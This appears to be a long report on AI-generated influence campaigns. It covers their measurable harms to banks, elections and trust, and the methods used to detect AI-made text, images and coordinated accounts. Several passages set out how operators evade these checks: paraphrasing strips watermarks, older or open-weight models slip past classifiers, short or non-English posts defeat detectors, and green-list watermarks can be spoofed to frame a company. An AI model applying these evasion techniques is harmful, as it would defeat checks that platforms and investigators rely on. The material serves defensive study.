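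*Bank Run, Interrupted* tests replies that a bank might send its customers during a panic. A language model simulated a representative population of depositors, who were shown a viral post designed to cause panic and a randomly varied response from the bank. After the simulated answers were checked against human ones, the chances of withdrawal were used in a model of how panic spreads between neighbouring depositors. A bank can use this method to test many messages without alarming real customers. But the simulation imitates what people say they would do, which is also the main weakness of the British study. None of these studies observed withdrawals caused by a false story.

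Copied brands are easier to document than bank runs. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian imitations of trusted news outlets rose by 850% in a year. That could be a rise from 10 to 95 or from 1,000 to 9,500, and it measures only how much the operators produced. A fake BBC report can hurt the BBC if viewers take it for the broadcaster's own mistake or later doubt a real report, but neither loss appears in invoices or sales figures.

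A campaign can draw a small firm into a false story about someone else. Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* describes a fake copy of an estate agent's website, made for a Storm-1516 campaign. The operators registered its address on 21 October 2025, six days before the campaign began. The agent was useful to them because it represented the actual property in their story. A firm copied in this way may have to answer journalists and reassure clients about a sale that never took place, though Alethea, which sells monitoring software, does not estimate the cost.

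Some campaigns attack a company because of its industry. OpenAI compares the false leak claim with a 2022 campaign by Spamouflage against Lynas Rare Earths, which was planning a processing plant in Texas. Spamouflage later attacked two other firms after they announced new production capacity in North America. A delayed permit could cost such a firm more than insulted customers would, but the firm would have to show that the posts caused the delay.

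The cost of responding is probably the most certain of these losses, though the least dramatic. The British study recommended that banks monitor social media and link this to their withdrawal records. Revolut, a London-based financial company, said it already watched for emerging threats in real time. If 100 banks each employed two people at £50,000 a year to do this work, they would together spend £10 million a year, even when no rumour appeared. No single campaign would be responsible for that cost.

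### Elections, emergencies and diplomacy

Governments can document attempts to influence elections far more easily than they can show that those attempts affected the result. The cases from Romania, Moldova and the United States differ mainly in how the authorities responded to that uncertainty.

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been well behind in the polls, won the first round. Declassified intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers that had promoted him. AI-written content was not central to the case. The documents did not establish how many votes the promotion had won him, or whether he would have reached the second round without it.

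The court's annulment of Romania's election also did definite harm, because it cancelled more than nine million votes and forced the country to hold the election again in May 2025. Whether the campaign or the court did more harm depends on what makes an election fair. If hidden funding and coordination are enough to make an election unfair, the court did not need to know how many people they had persuaded. But the published evidence was insufficient if a court should overturn a result only when interference probably changed it.

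Russian state-media staff had spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, but her party kept its majority in the September 2025 election, and the result stood. The claims did not bring down the government, but the party might have won more seats without them.

Russian operators also targeted the US midterm elections of November 2026. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, describes fake videos that imitated CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. The videos accused Democratic Senate candidates in at least nine states, including Georgia, Ohio and Maine, of corruption, antisemitism and other faults. Graphika attributed the videos to Operation Overload, a Kremlin-linked group that often imitates news outlets. US officials thought the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than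 some earlier ones.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said in October that there was no sign of any ability or intention to interfere with voting itself. He was relying on classified reports that outsiders cannot check, but his statement is fairly credible because his party was the main target and would have gained from a more alarming account. Lisa Kaplan, founder of Alethea, told NPR that late posts of this kind aim to affect who votes by provoking anger or fear. Proving such an effect would require knowing who saw the videos and whether they then voted, and no public dataset combines the two.

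In an emergency, officials have little time to check a claim, and people could die if they ignore a true one. After the Pentagon image appeared, a Pentagon spokesman and the fire department in Arlington, Virginia, had to say that there had been no explosion. Officials can deny a false claim quickly if the place is easy to check. Checking a fake picture of a breached dam in a remote valley would take much longer, and a crew sent there would not be available elsewhere.

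Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes how Iranian state media and sympathetic networks used AI-generated content to exaggerate Iran's military strength in its conflict with the United States and Israel. It cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue finding that Iranian diplomatic accounts, which often posted AI-generated memes, received nearly a billion views in 50 days. These accounts were openly Iranian, so their reach is not evidence of what a covert campaign could do, and many of the memes were mockery that nobody would take for fact. Recorded Future concludes that AI sped up methods Iran already used. It also warns that such content may erode citizens' trust in their governments, but this is a forecast that the view count does not test.

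A false story can also affect diplomacy, where it may need to convince only one powerful person. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that JD Vance, the US vice president, repeated one of the network's false stories. This may do more for a campaign against American support for Ukraine than a million ordinary views. There is no proof that the story changed any decision. Vance was already sceptical of aid to Ukraine, and politicians often repeat a story because it suits their existing views.

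### When people doubt true evidence

A person with something to hide can benefit from other people's fakes. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that anyone can fabricate a recording, a politician can claim that a real, damaging recording is fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from calling a real scandal misinformation. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation, and others saw no reply. The reply either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to back the politician.

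Against written reports, both denials raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest to medium effect for political psychology. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

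Video was much harder to deny. In three of four comparisons, calling a real video a deepfake brought the politician no significant benefit. The exception was the appeal to supporters in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Growing awareness of deepfakes might explain this, as the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. The recent election or a different group of participants might also explain it. The fieldwork ended before convincing AI video became cheap and common, so denials of video may work better now.

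Schiff and colleagues found that politicians won more support by calling a story misinformation than by apologizing, but not significantly more than by plainly denying it. Politicians have always been able to issue plain denials, so this result does not show that AI has made lying more effective than it used to be. Calling a story fake also did not reduce people's trust in the media compared with saying nothing. That trust was already low, at between 23% and 33% in the groups that saw no reply, and one false denial may be too little to lower it further. In a separate experiment, they found that fact-checking could remove the politician's gain in support.

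Voice cloning can also make trials slower and more expensive, even when the evidence is real. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander who faces a genuine video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned his voice. The paper notes that this claim can help him even if the judges reject it. The prosecution may have to find the person who filmed the order, hire experts and defend every step by which the file reached the court. Victims then wait longer for a verdict.

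*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, to a reasonable viewer, that a recording with no proof of origin is fake. Suppose 90 genuine and 10 fake damaging recordings are in circulation. If none has proof of origin, a politician can point to a 10% chance that any given one is fake. Now suppose 80 of the genuine recordings have a provenance record, signed data attached to a file that states how it was made and edited. If forgers cannot copy the signature, those 80 are beyond dispute. That leaves 10 genuine and 10 fake recordings without a record, so the chance that one of these is fake rises to 50%.

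Provenance records protect the people who use them but make everyone else's evidence less believable. A television company can afford to sign its footage digitally, but a villager who films soldiers on an old phone may not be able to, which would make it easier for the soldiers to deny what they did.

The calculation assumes that viewers think about how common fakes are, and many do not. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the 106 most-liked comments on a March 2024 post containing a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it clashed with their politics, and the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine recording from a source they disliked. The largest reported category, 37%, attacked the person who had shared it. Some people accepted the recording as real and objected only to the caption. The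 most-liked comments are a poor sample of an audience, though, because the angriest often get the most likes.

People can learn to spot fakes without coming to distrust everything. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved participants' ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points and did not reduce their trust in real images. The study used only still images, so the results may not apply to video or audio.

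### The arithmetic of a diffuse loss

Most of the losses described so far are small for each victim. Suppose a false story about a bank leads 200,000 customers to pay a $15 fee to move their savings elsewhere. Together they lose $3 million, but $15 is too little to give any one of them a reason to sue. Even if filing a complaint were free and took two hours, a customer whose complaint succeeded would recover only $7.50 for each hour spent.

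The $3 million is also an upper limit on the damage the campaign did, since some customers would have moved their savings that week anyway. If the campaign caused only a tenth of the loss, it did $300,000 of damage. That averages $1.50 per customer, but in this case about 20,000 people lost $15 each because of the story, and the other 180,000 would have paid the fee anyway.

In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If nothing distinguishes the 20,000 victims from the other 180,000 customers, each customer has a one in ten chance of being a victim. Every individual claim would fail, whatever the size of the fee, even though the campaign took $300,000 from the group. The claims would also fail if the campaign had caused half of the loss, because an even chance is not "more likely than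 not".

To estimate the campaign's share, a researcher needs to compare people who saw the story with similar people who did not. The share is the difference between the two groups' rates, divided by the rate among those who saw it. Suppose 4 million customers saw the story and 5% of them, or 200,000, paid the fee. The table shows how the estimate depends on the rate among similar customers who did not see the story.

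| Rate among similar customers who did not see the story | Fees that customers would have paid anyway | Extra fees because of the campaign | Campaign's share | Loss it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% | $1,500,000 |
| 4.0% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20% | $600,000 |
| 4.5% | 180,000 | 20,000 | 10% | $300,000 |
| 5.0% | 200,000 | 0 | 0% | $0 |

If the true figure is 4.5%, an error of half a percentage point would either double the estimated loss or remove it, depending on the direction. Errors of that size are hard to avoid. Customers who were already nervous are more likely to search for news about their bank, so they see the story more often, but they would also have moved more money without it. This makes the campaign look more harmful than it was. The opposite happens when someone reads the story and tells a neighbour, who then moves her savings. The neighbour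 is counted as not having seen the story, so her withdrawal raises the rate in the comparison group and hides some of the damage.

The two groups are also difficult to identify. The platform knows which accounts saw the story and the bank knows which customers paid the fee, but they don't normally share these records, and privacy law may prevent them from doing so. Outside researchers have even less data. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) examines the claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian internet company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. The evidence did not support the claim, and researchers' shrinking access to platform data made it harder to check. If outsiders cannot establish whether thousands of accounts have stopped posting, they have little hope of working out which readers moved their savings because of a post.

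Comparing the week of the story with an ordinary week needs no such records, but it cannot separate the story's effect from other causes, such as a rival's better interest rate. A randomised comparison could do so if a platform hid the story from a random half of its users and the bank counted the fees in each half. But the platform would have to know that the story was false and keep showing it to the other half, which would be hard to defend to any customer who paid the $15.

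## Detecting content made by AI

One way to look for a misinformation campaign is to check whether AI made the content. Investigators can search text, pictures or recordings for traces that AI models tend to leave, or for a mark that the generator added on purpose. Looking for traces needs no help from the AI company, but it produces many mistakes. A mark is much more reliable when it is present, but many generators don't add one, and the people running a campaign can often remove it.

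### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, developers collect texts by people and by machines, label them, and adjust a small language model until it gives the machine texts higher scores. They then choose a threshold above which the classifier flags a text. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text. A catch rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the classifier wrongly flags.

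Classifiers do very well on text that resembles their training examples. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on one model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites.

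Classifiers have the most trouble with new models. On the day a model comes out, developers can train a classifier only on text from the model's predecessors. The researchers simulated this situation, and their classifiers still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new models. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These were the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

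Updating a classifier for new models can also leave gaps in its coverage of older ones. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so an operator could evade a modern detector by going back to an old model. Running all 23 classifiers together closed most of these gaps but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

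The commercial detector Pangram showed the same tradeoff in a more extreme form. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Abstracts are more uniform than propaganda, so these exact rates will not apply to a fake news site. The pattern is still a problem for investigators, because the model Pangram missed most often, Muse-Glimmer, is open-weight, and they cannot trace its use through an AI company's records.

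### Text that is too predictable

Other detectors need no training examples because they measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually picks a likely one, so its text is often predictable to another model. People choose unlikely words more often. After "the bank closed its", a model might give "doors" a probability of 40% and "curtains" 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm of a word's probability measures how surprising the word is, which gives 0.9 for "doors" and 6.9 for "curtains". The average over a whole text is its log-perplexity, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote it.

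This simple test fails when the subject is strange. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A model that had not seen the request assigned the words in the answer lower probabilities, on average, than the words in a typical human text.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. A model tends to settle on wording that it rates more highly than the nearby alternatives, so almost any small change makes its text less probable. A person's wording has no such special position, and small changes may raise its probability or lower it. The score is

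d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the text, x̃ is an altered version and p is the probability that the model gives to a text. In the main experiment, a second model replaced two-word stretches until it had changed 15% of the words, and it did this 100 times for each text. Suppose a text has a log-probability of −210 and its altered versions average −225. The score is 15, which points to a machine. If the values are −260 and −262, the score is only 2, as it might be for a human text. DetectGPT also divides the score by the spread of the altered versions' log-probabilities, which makes it slightly more accurate.

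DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95 on fake news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model from 2022, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers mostly scored texts with the same model that had written them, which an investigator can rarely do. DetectGPT also has to score 100 altered versions of each text, which takes time. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this repeated scoring by comparing each token with the alternatives at that point.

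The Binoculars detector handles the capybara problem with a ratio:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The numerator of the Binoculars score is the log-perplexity, which measures how surprising the text's words are to a model. The denominator, which Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity, measures how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first at the same points in the text. It estimates how surprising any machine's writing on that subject would be. The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, so its cross-perplexity was about 3.0. Although the subject was odd, the words were less surprising than this baseline. Binoculars flags text that scores below about 0.90 as machine-written, so it classified this text correctly.

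In its first tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Later results are much worse. On the scientific abstracts, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two other free detectors each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every model. The survey *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which Binoculars had an AUC of at least 0.88 on text by several models but only 0.55 on text by Claude, which many of the campaigns described earlier used.

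Results also depend on which language models a detector uses. In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) ran the detector Binoculars on two collections of texts at a false positive rate of 5%. It caught 33% and 37% of the machine texts when it used Qwen3-8B, but 57% and 70% when it used an older Llama model. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found that detectors that need no training were also sensitive to the choice of model, and that trained detectors became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. An investigator who gets a clear result from one detector should therefore try a second one that works differently.

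### Short posts, other languages and edited text

Most posts in an influence operation are short, and detectors are weakest on short text. A score averaged over 200 tokens is fairly stable, but one odd word can dominate an average over 10. Janga and Zhan (2026) measured this effect on Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews in *How Short Is Too Short?* The middle column of the table shows how much machine text the detector Binoculars caught when they set a separate threshold for each length to keep the false positive rate near 5%. The last column shows the effect on human text of setting one threshold on 200-token passages and using it at every length.

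| Length in tokens | Machine text caught, with a threshold for that length | Human text wrongly flagged, with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

Janga and Zhan also derived how fast a fixed threshold's false positive rate rises as texts get shorter. If the average score of human text does not change with length, the false positive rate at length n is 1 − Φ(z√(n/N)). Here N is the length used to set the threshold, z is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the human average at that length, and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate has a z of 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root is one half, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the human average and the detector flags 12.2%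 of human texts. Some other detectors miss almost all AI text in short passages because their average score for human text shifts.

Training detectors on realistic data helps them identify short AI-generated posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and had two models imitate those users in the same conversations. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.67 on single messages, while the best classifier trained on such imitations reached 0.97. On posts by real AI-run accounts on Twitter, the trained classifiers reached only about 0.72. Those accounts had posted messages that revealed they were AI-run, so accounts with more careful operators would probably be harder to detect.

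Detection accuracy also depends on language. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT largely fail in scripts such as Chinese, Arabic and Cyrillic. The models behind them break words in these scripts into many small fragments, which makes the probabilities unstable. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) compared detectors for Central European languages and found that training in the target language worked best. Training in one language does not always carry over to another. The SPADE detector scored 99.5 out of 100 on English after training on German, but 64.5 on German after training on English, and its developers could not explain why.

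In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), three existing detectors caught about three-quarters of posts that models had tailored to particular groups and platforms. They caught 72% in Ukrainian and 82% in Hungarian. Bengali, the language of the Bangladeshi operation, is not among the 17 languages that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested or the eight in the largest multilingual benchmark.

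That benchmark, *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), contains 3.46 million samples and also tests edited text. One of its strongest classifiers scored 99.96 out of 100 on familiar text, but only 73 after another program had paraphrased the machine-written texts. Such paraphrasing takes operators little extra effort, since sites such as Malaysia Pulse already rewrite text repeatedly when producing their articles.

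Wu and colleagues added a third category for human text that a model has polished, expanded or condensed. With three categories, the same classifier scored 97 on familiar text and 76 on languages missing from its training. The extra category is important for fairness because a journalist who writes in a second language and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar has used AI, but the article isn't machine-made in the same sense as the Bangladeshi batches.

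SPADE is a recent attempt to fix several of these weaknesses. It learns two strings of numbers that a language model reads before the text, one that prepares it for machine writing and one for human writing. The text is labeled according to which string makes it easier for the model to predict. At a false positive rate of 5%, SPADE caught 93% and 84% of the machine texts in the two collections where Binoculars had struggled, and it kept an AUC of 0.98 on texts of only 75 tokens. It caught 41% of paraphrased texts. Better training seems able to improve detection of short texts, but even the best methods still do poorly on paraphrased ones.

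### Images, audio and video

Detectors for other media also look for traces. An image generator may leave regular patterns in the pixels, a cloned voice may lack natural breathing, and a fake speaker's lips may not match the sounds. Graphika's analysts noticed this mismatch in Spamouflage's presenters. Messaging apps compress files when people forward them, which destroys many of the finer traces.

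These detectors do much worse outside the laboratory. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, the winning program was right about 83% of the time on videos like those it had trained on, and about 65% of the time on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested free detectors on fakes that people had shared online in 2024. AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates fake files from real ones, was 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. A fall of that size takes a nearly perfect detector to roughly the level of guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of today's detectors. But detectors have a lasting disadvantage outside the laboratory,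 because developers train them on fakes they can collect in bulk, and the people running a campaign can use a newer generator than the ones that made those fakes.

A fake may also be only partly synthetic. If someone puts a cloned voice over genuine footage of a minister, a detector that examines only the images will miss the fake because the images are real.

### When most posts are human

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about half the time when it flags something. Suppose a platform carries a million posts and machines wrote 1% of them, or 10,000. A detector catches 90% of these, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 human posts, or 9,900. Only 48% of its 18,900 flags are right, because there are 99 times as many human posts as machine-written ones.

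The next table applies the same calculation to measured error rates. Pangram's rates come from scientific abstracts, so its rows illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict its performance on social media.

| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Binoculars on 50-token texts | 2,160 | 49,500 | 4% |
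| SPADE on the harder of its two collections | 8,400 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Pangram on rewrites by GPT-5 | 9,350 | 198 | 98% |
| Pangram on rewrites by Muse-Glimmer | 2,025 | 198 | 91% |

Binoculars and SPADE do poorly mainly because the researchers allowed them to flag 5% of human text. Hans and colleagues argue for this reason that detectors should aim for a very low false positive rate. Most studies instead report AUC, which can look excellent even for a detector that is useless on a platform where most text is human. On these figures, Pangram's flags are trustworthy, but it misses four-fifths of one model's output. Its true false positive rate is also uncertain, because the estimate rests on only one error in 5,000. The rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%, which would lower the share in the last row to 65%.

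Real error rates may also be higher than in the example. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran a detector on 33,216 Reddit posts, each cut to 300 words, and the detector flagged 1.4% of them. If people wrote all of those posts, only 39% of flags on the imaginary platform would be correct at that error rate. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.2% of the others. Error rates have been far higher for non-native speakers. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English essays by foreign students. A platform that deleted posts because detectors flagged them would silence many of the exiles and activists whom influence operations attack.

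A detector's flags are more likely to be correct if an investigator is selective about what to test. If half of the million posts came from machines, the detector in the example would make 450,000 correct flags and 5,000 wrong ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. A detector is therefore much more informative about accounts that already look suspicious for another reason than about posts chosen at random.

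### A limit on every detector

Better engineering can reduce these errors only so far. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the AUC of any detector, however clever, obeys

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. If 30% of machine posts and 20% of human posts contain a dash, then testing for a dash gives a difference of 0.1. TV is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test could give. It is 0 if machines write exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could have come from both.

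At any threshold, a detector is a yes-or-no test, so its catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The highest possible curve therefore starts at a catch rate of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate, and stops at 100%. The area under that curve, the AUC, is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. When TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875. At 0.2 the limit is 0.68, and at 0 it is 0.5, no better than guessing. The detector in the base-rate example, with a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, would require a TV of at least 0.89.

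Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text will shrink as models get better at imitating people. In their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, it fell as the models grew. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that this would continue, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test. Later evidence is also mixed. Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relationship between a model's release date and how often Pangram missed its text, and GPT-5's text was the easiest to detect. AI companies train their chatbots to be helpful in a consistent style, not to sound like a random person on Telegram. But an operator can ask for such an imitation, and the messages in Trokhymovych and colleagues' study became harder to detect when the model had examples of the user's earlier conversations.

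The best reply to the bound is that investigators rarely have to judge a single post. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that many samples from one source make detection possible again, as long as human and machine text are not identical. For n independent samples, the total variation distance between the two approaches 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−nC), where C is positive and depends on how different the two kinds of text are. When the distance for a single post (TV) is small, the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV means collecting about four times as many posts.

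With the dash test, for example, an investigator can learn almost nothing from one post, because 20% of human posts also contain a dash. In 100 posts from one account, a machine would use a dash in about 30 and a person in about 20. Each count would typically vary by only four or five by chance, so ranking accounts by this clue alone would put a machine account above a human one about 95% of the time.

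Trokhymovych and colleagues found the same improvement in practice. When they averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the AUC of one classifier on the real Twitter accounts rose from 0.72 to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for 0.97. However, averaging requires all the samples to come from the same source, and operators can break this condition. The Fish Food operation spread its tweets over several accounts, and mixing machine posts with a person's own in one account would also make the average less informative. Before pooling posts from different accounts, an investigator has to establish that the accounts belong to the same operation.

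### Watermarks

A watermark avoids the problem of telling two similar kinds of writing apart, because the generator makes its own output different on purpose. In the best-known design, the generator uses a secret key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and does this afresh for every word. It then leans slightly towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count. (Real systems use tokens, but words make the explanation simpler.)

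The test asks how many green words an unmarked text would contain by chance. If a share g of the vocabulary is green each time, then each of the text's T words has a probability g of being green. The expected number is gT. Each word adds g(1 − g) to the variance, so the standard deviation is √(T g (1 − g)). If the text contains G green words, the number of standard deviations above the expected value is

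z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

If half of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words is expected to contain 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 130 green words therefore has a z-score of 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Just over one unmarked text in 100,000 would score this high by chance. Among 990,000 human posts of that length, the test would wrongly flag about 13, compared with 9,900 for the detector in the base-rate example.

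This test is also weaker on short posts. A 20-word post with the same share of green words has 13 of them, which gives a z-score of only 1.3. About 13% of unmarked posts of that length would contain at least that many.

Paraphrasing removes the mark because the new words no longer come mostly from the green lists. Sadasivan and colleagues ran watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphrasing model several times. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage. Human raters judged the grammar good in 89% of the paraphrased versions but gave only 70% high marks for keeping the original content, though changes in content may not matter to someone writing fake news. The researchers also showed that an attacker can query a watermarked model until they can infer its green lists, then write an offensive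 text that carries the mark, so a company could be blamed for text its model didn't write.

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. For text, the model draws several candidates for the next word, uses a secret key to give each a random score, and picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each round. Marked text contains more high-scoring words than unmarked text, and the detector measures this excess. Google tested the method on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no meaningful difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. For images, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and another detects the pattern. Google designed this mark to survive cropping and compression.

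A SynthID detector finds only SynthID watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that watermarks can stop misuse only if every major generator has one, since an operator can otherwise choose a model without one. Some laws now require companies to mark AI content, but someone who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermark off. The operators of Storm-1516 apparently used open-weight models.

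### Provenance records and missing marks

A provenance record is attached to a file rather than hidden in its content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard records what it did, adds a hash (a short code computed from the file), and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if even one pixel has changed since the signing.

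The provenance record can establish which tool or organisation signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the picture is true. A photographer can stage a scene or photograph a screen, and the camera will sign the result. Someone can also add a misleading caption when posting a picture whose record is accurate.

Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot makes a new file without one, and many platforms delete the attached data when a user uploads a picture. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a note under the description.

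A missing mark does not prove how a file was made. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are AI-generated, and 300 of those still carry a mark. The newsroom can label the 300 with confidence. The 9,700 unmarked pictures include the other 700 AI-generated ones, so a missing mark only lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 10% to 7.2%. If readers came to assume that every AI picture has a label, they would find the 700 more convincing than they would have before labels existed.

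### Machine-made and false

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify misinformation, because AI-written text can be true and people also write falsehoods. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI-written text appears in collections of real disinformation. They combined two trained classifiers and counted a text as AI-written only if one classified it that way with complete confidence and the other did not rule it out.

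One collection, MultiClaim, contains social media posts that match claims checked by professional fact-checkers. The share of posts that the classifiers flagged rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share was highest in Polish, at 4.7%, and French, at 4.2%. When Macko and colleagues tested the classifiers on labelled texts, at least 93% of the flags were right, so they concluded that models had written or modified at least 1.7% of the posts from 2023.

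That reasoning has a base-rate problem, because machines had written at least half of the labelled texts but only a tiny share of the real posts. On labelled social media posts, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.08% of human texts and caught 50% of machine texts. Of 10,000 posts from 2023, they flagged 185. At those error rates, about 106 of the flags would be false alarms and only 79 (43%) would be correct. Since the classifiers miss half of all machine text, the true number of machine-written posts would be about 158, or 1.6%. This makes the estimate of 1.7% plausible, but an investigator could not trust any single flag. The figure for 2021 is no higher than false alarms alone would produce. The rise between the two years is better evidence, provided that the classifiers' error rates stayed the same.

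A second collection contains news articles about US elections from 2023, which GPT-4 labelled real or fake and people then checked. The classifiers flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as AI-written. Using these flags to find fake news in 10,000 articles of each kind would catch 327 fakes, miss 9,673, and mislabel 261 real articles as fake. People probably wrote most of the fakes, even allowing for the machine text that the classifiers miss.

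The campaigns described earlier show the same mismatch. Some of Data Center Bandwagon's AI-made comic strips were accurate, so a detector could have correctly identified them as AI-made without finding anything false. A detector would also have correctly labeled the Dark Clark researchers' own articles as human-written, but that would not have exposed the false front.

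## Detecting accounts that act together

Coordination detection is the search for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Investigators can learn more by comparing accounts than by judging each post alone. For example, six strangers might criticise the same minister in the same week, but six accounts that also use the same five hashtags in the same order on the same day are probably connected. This method does not depend on whether people or models write the posts, so it can expose a campaign that a detector of AI text would miss.

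### Why investigators look at groups

Most early research on fake accounts tried to identify automated accounts, or bots, one at a time. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) pointed out that some suspicious behaviour looks innocent in any single account. Changing a username is ordinary, for example, but in March 2017 the researchers saw 23 Twitter accounts take the same username within five days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

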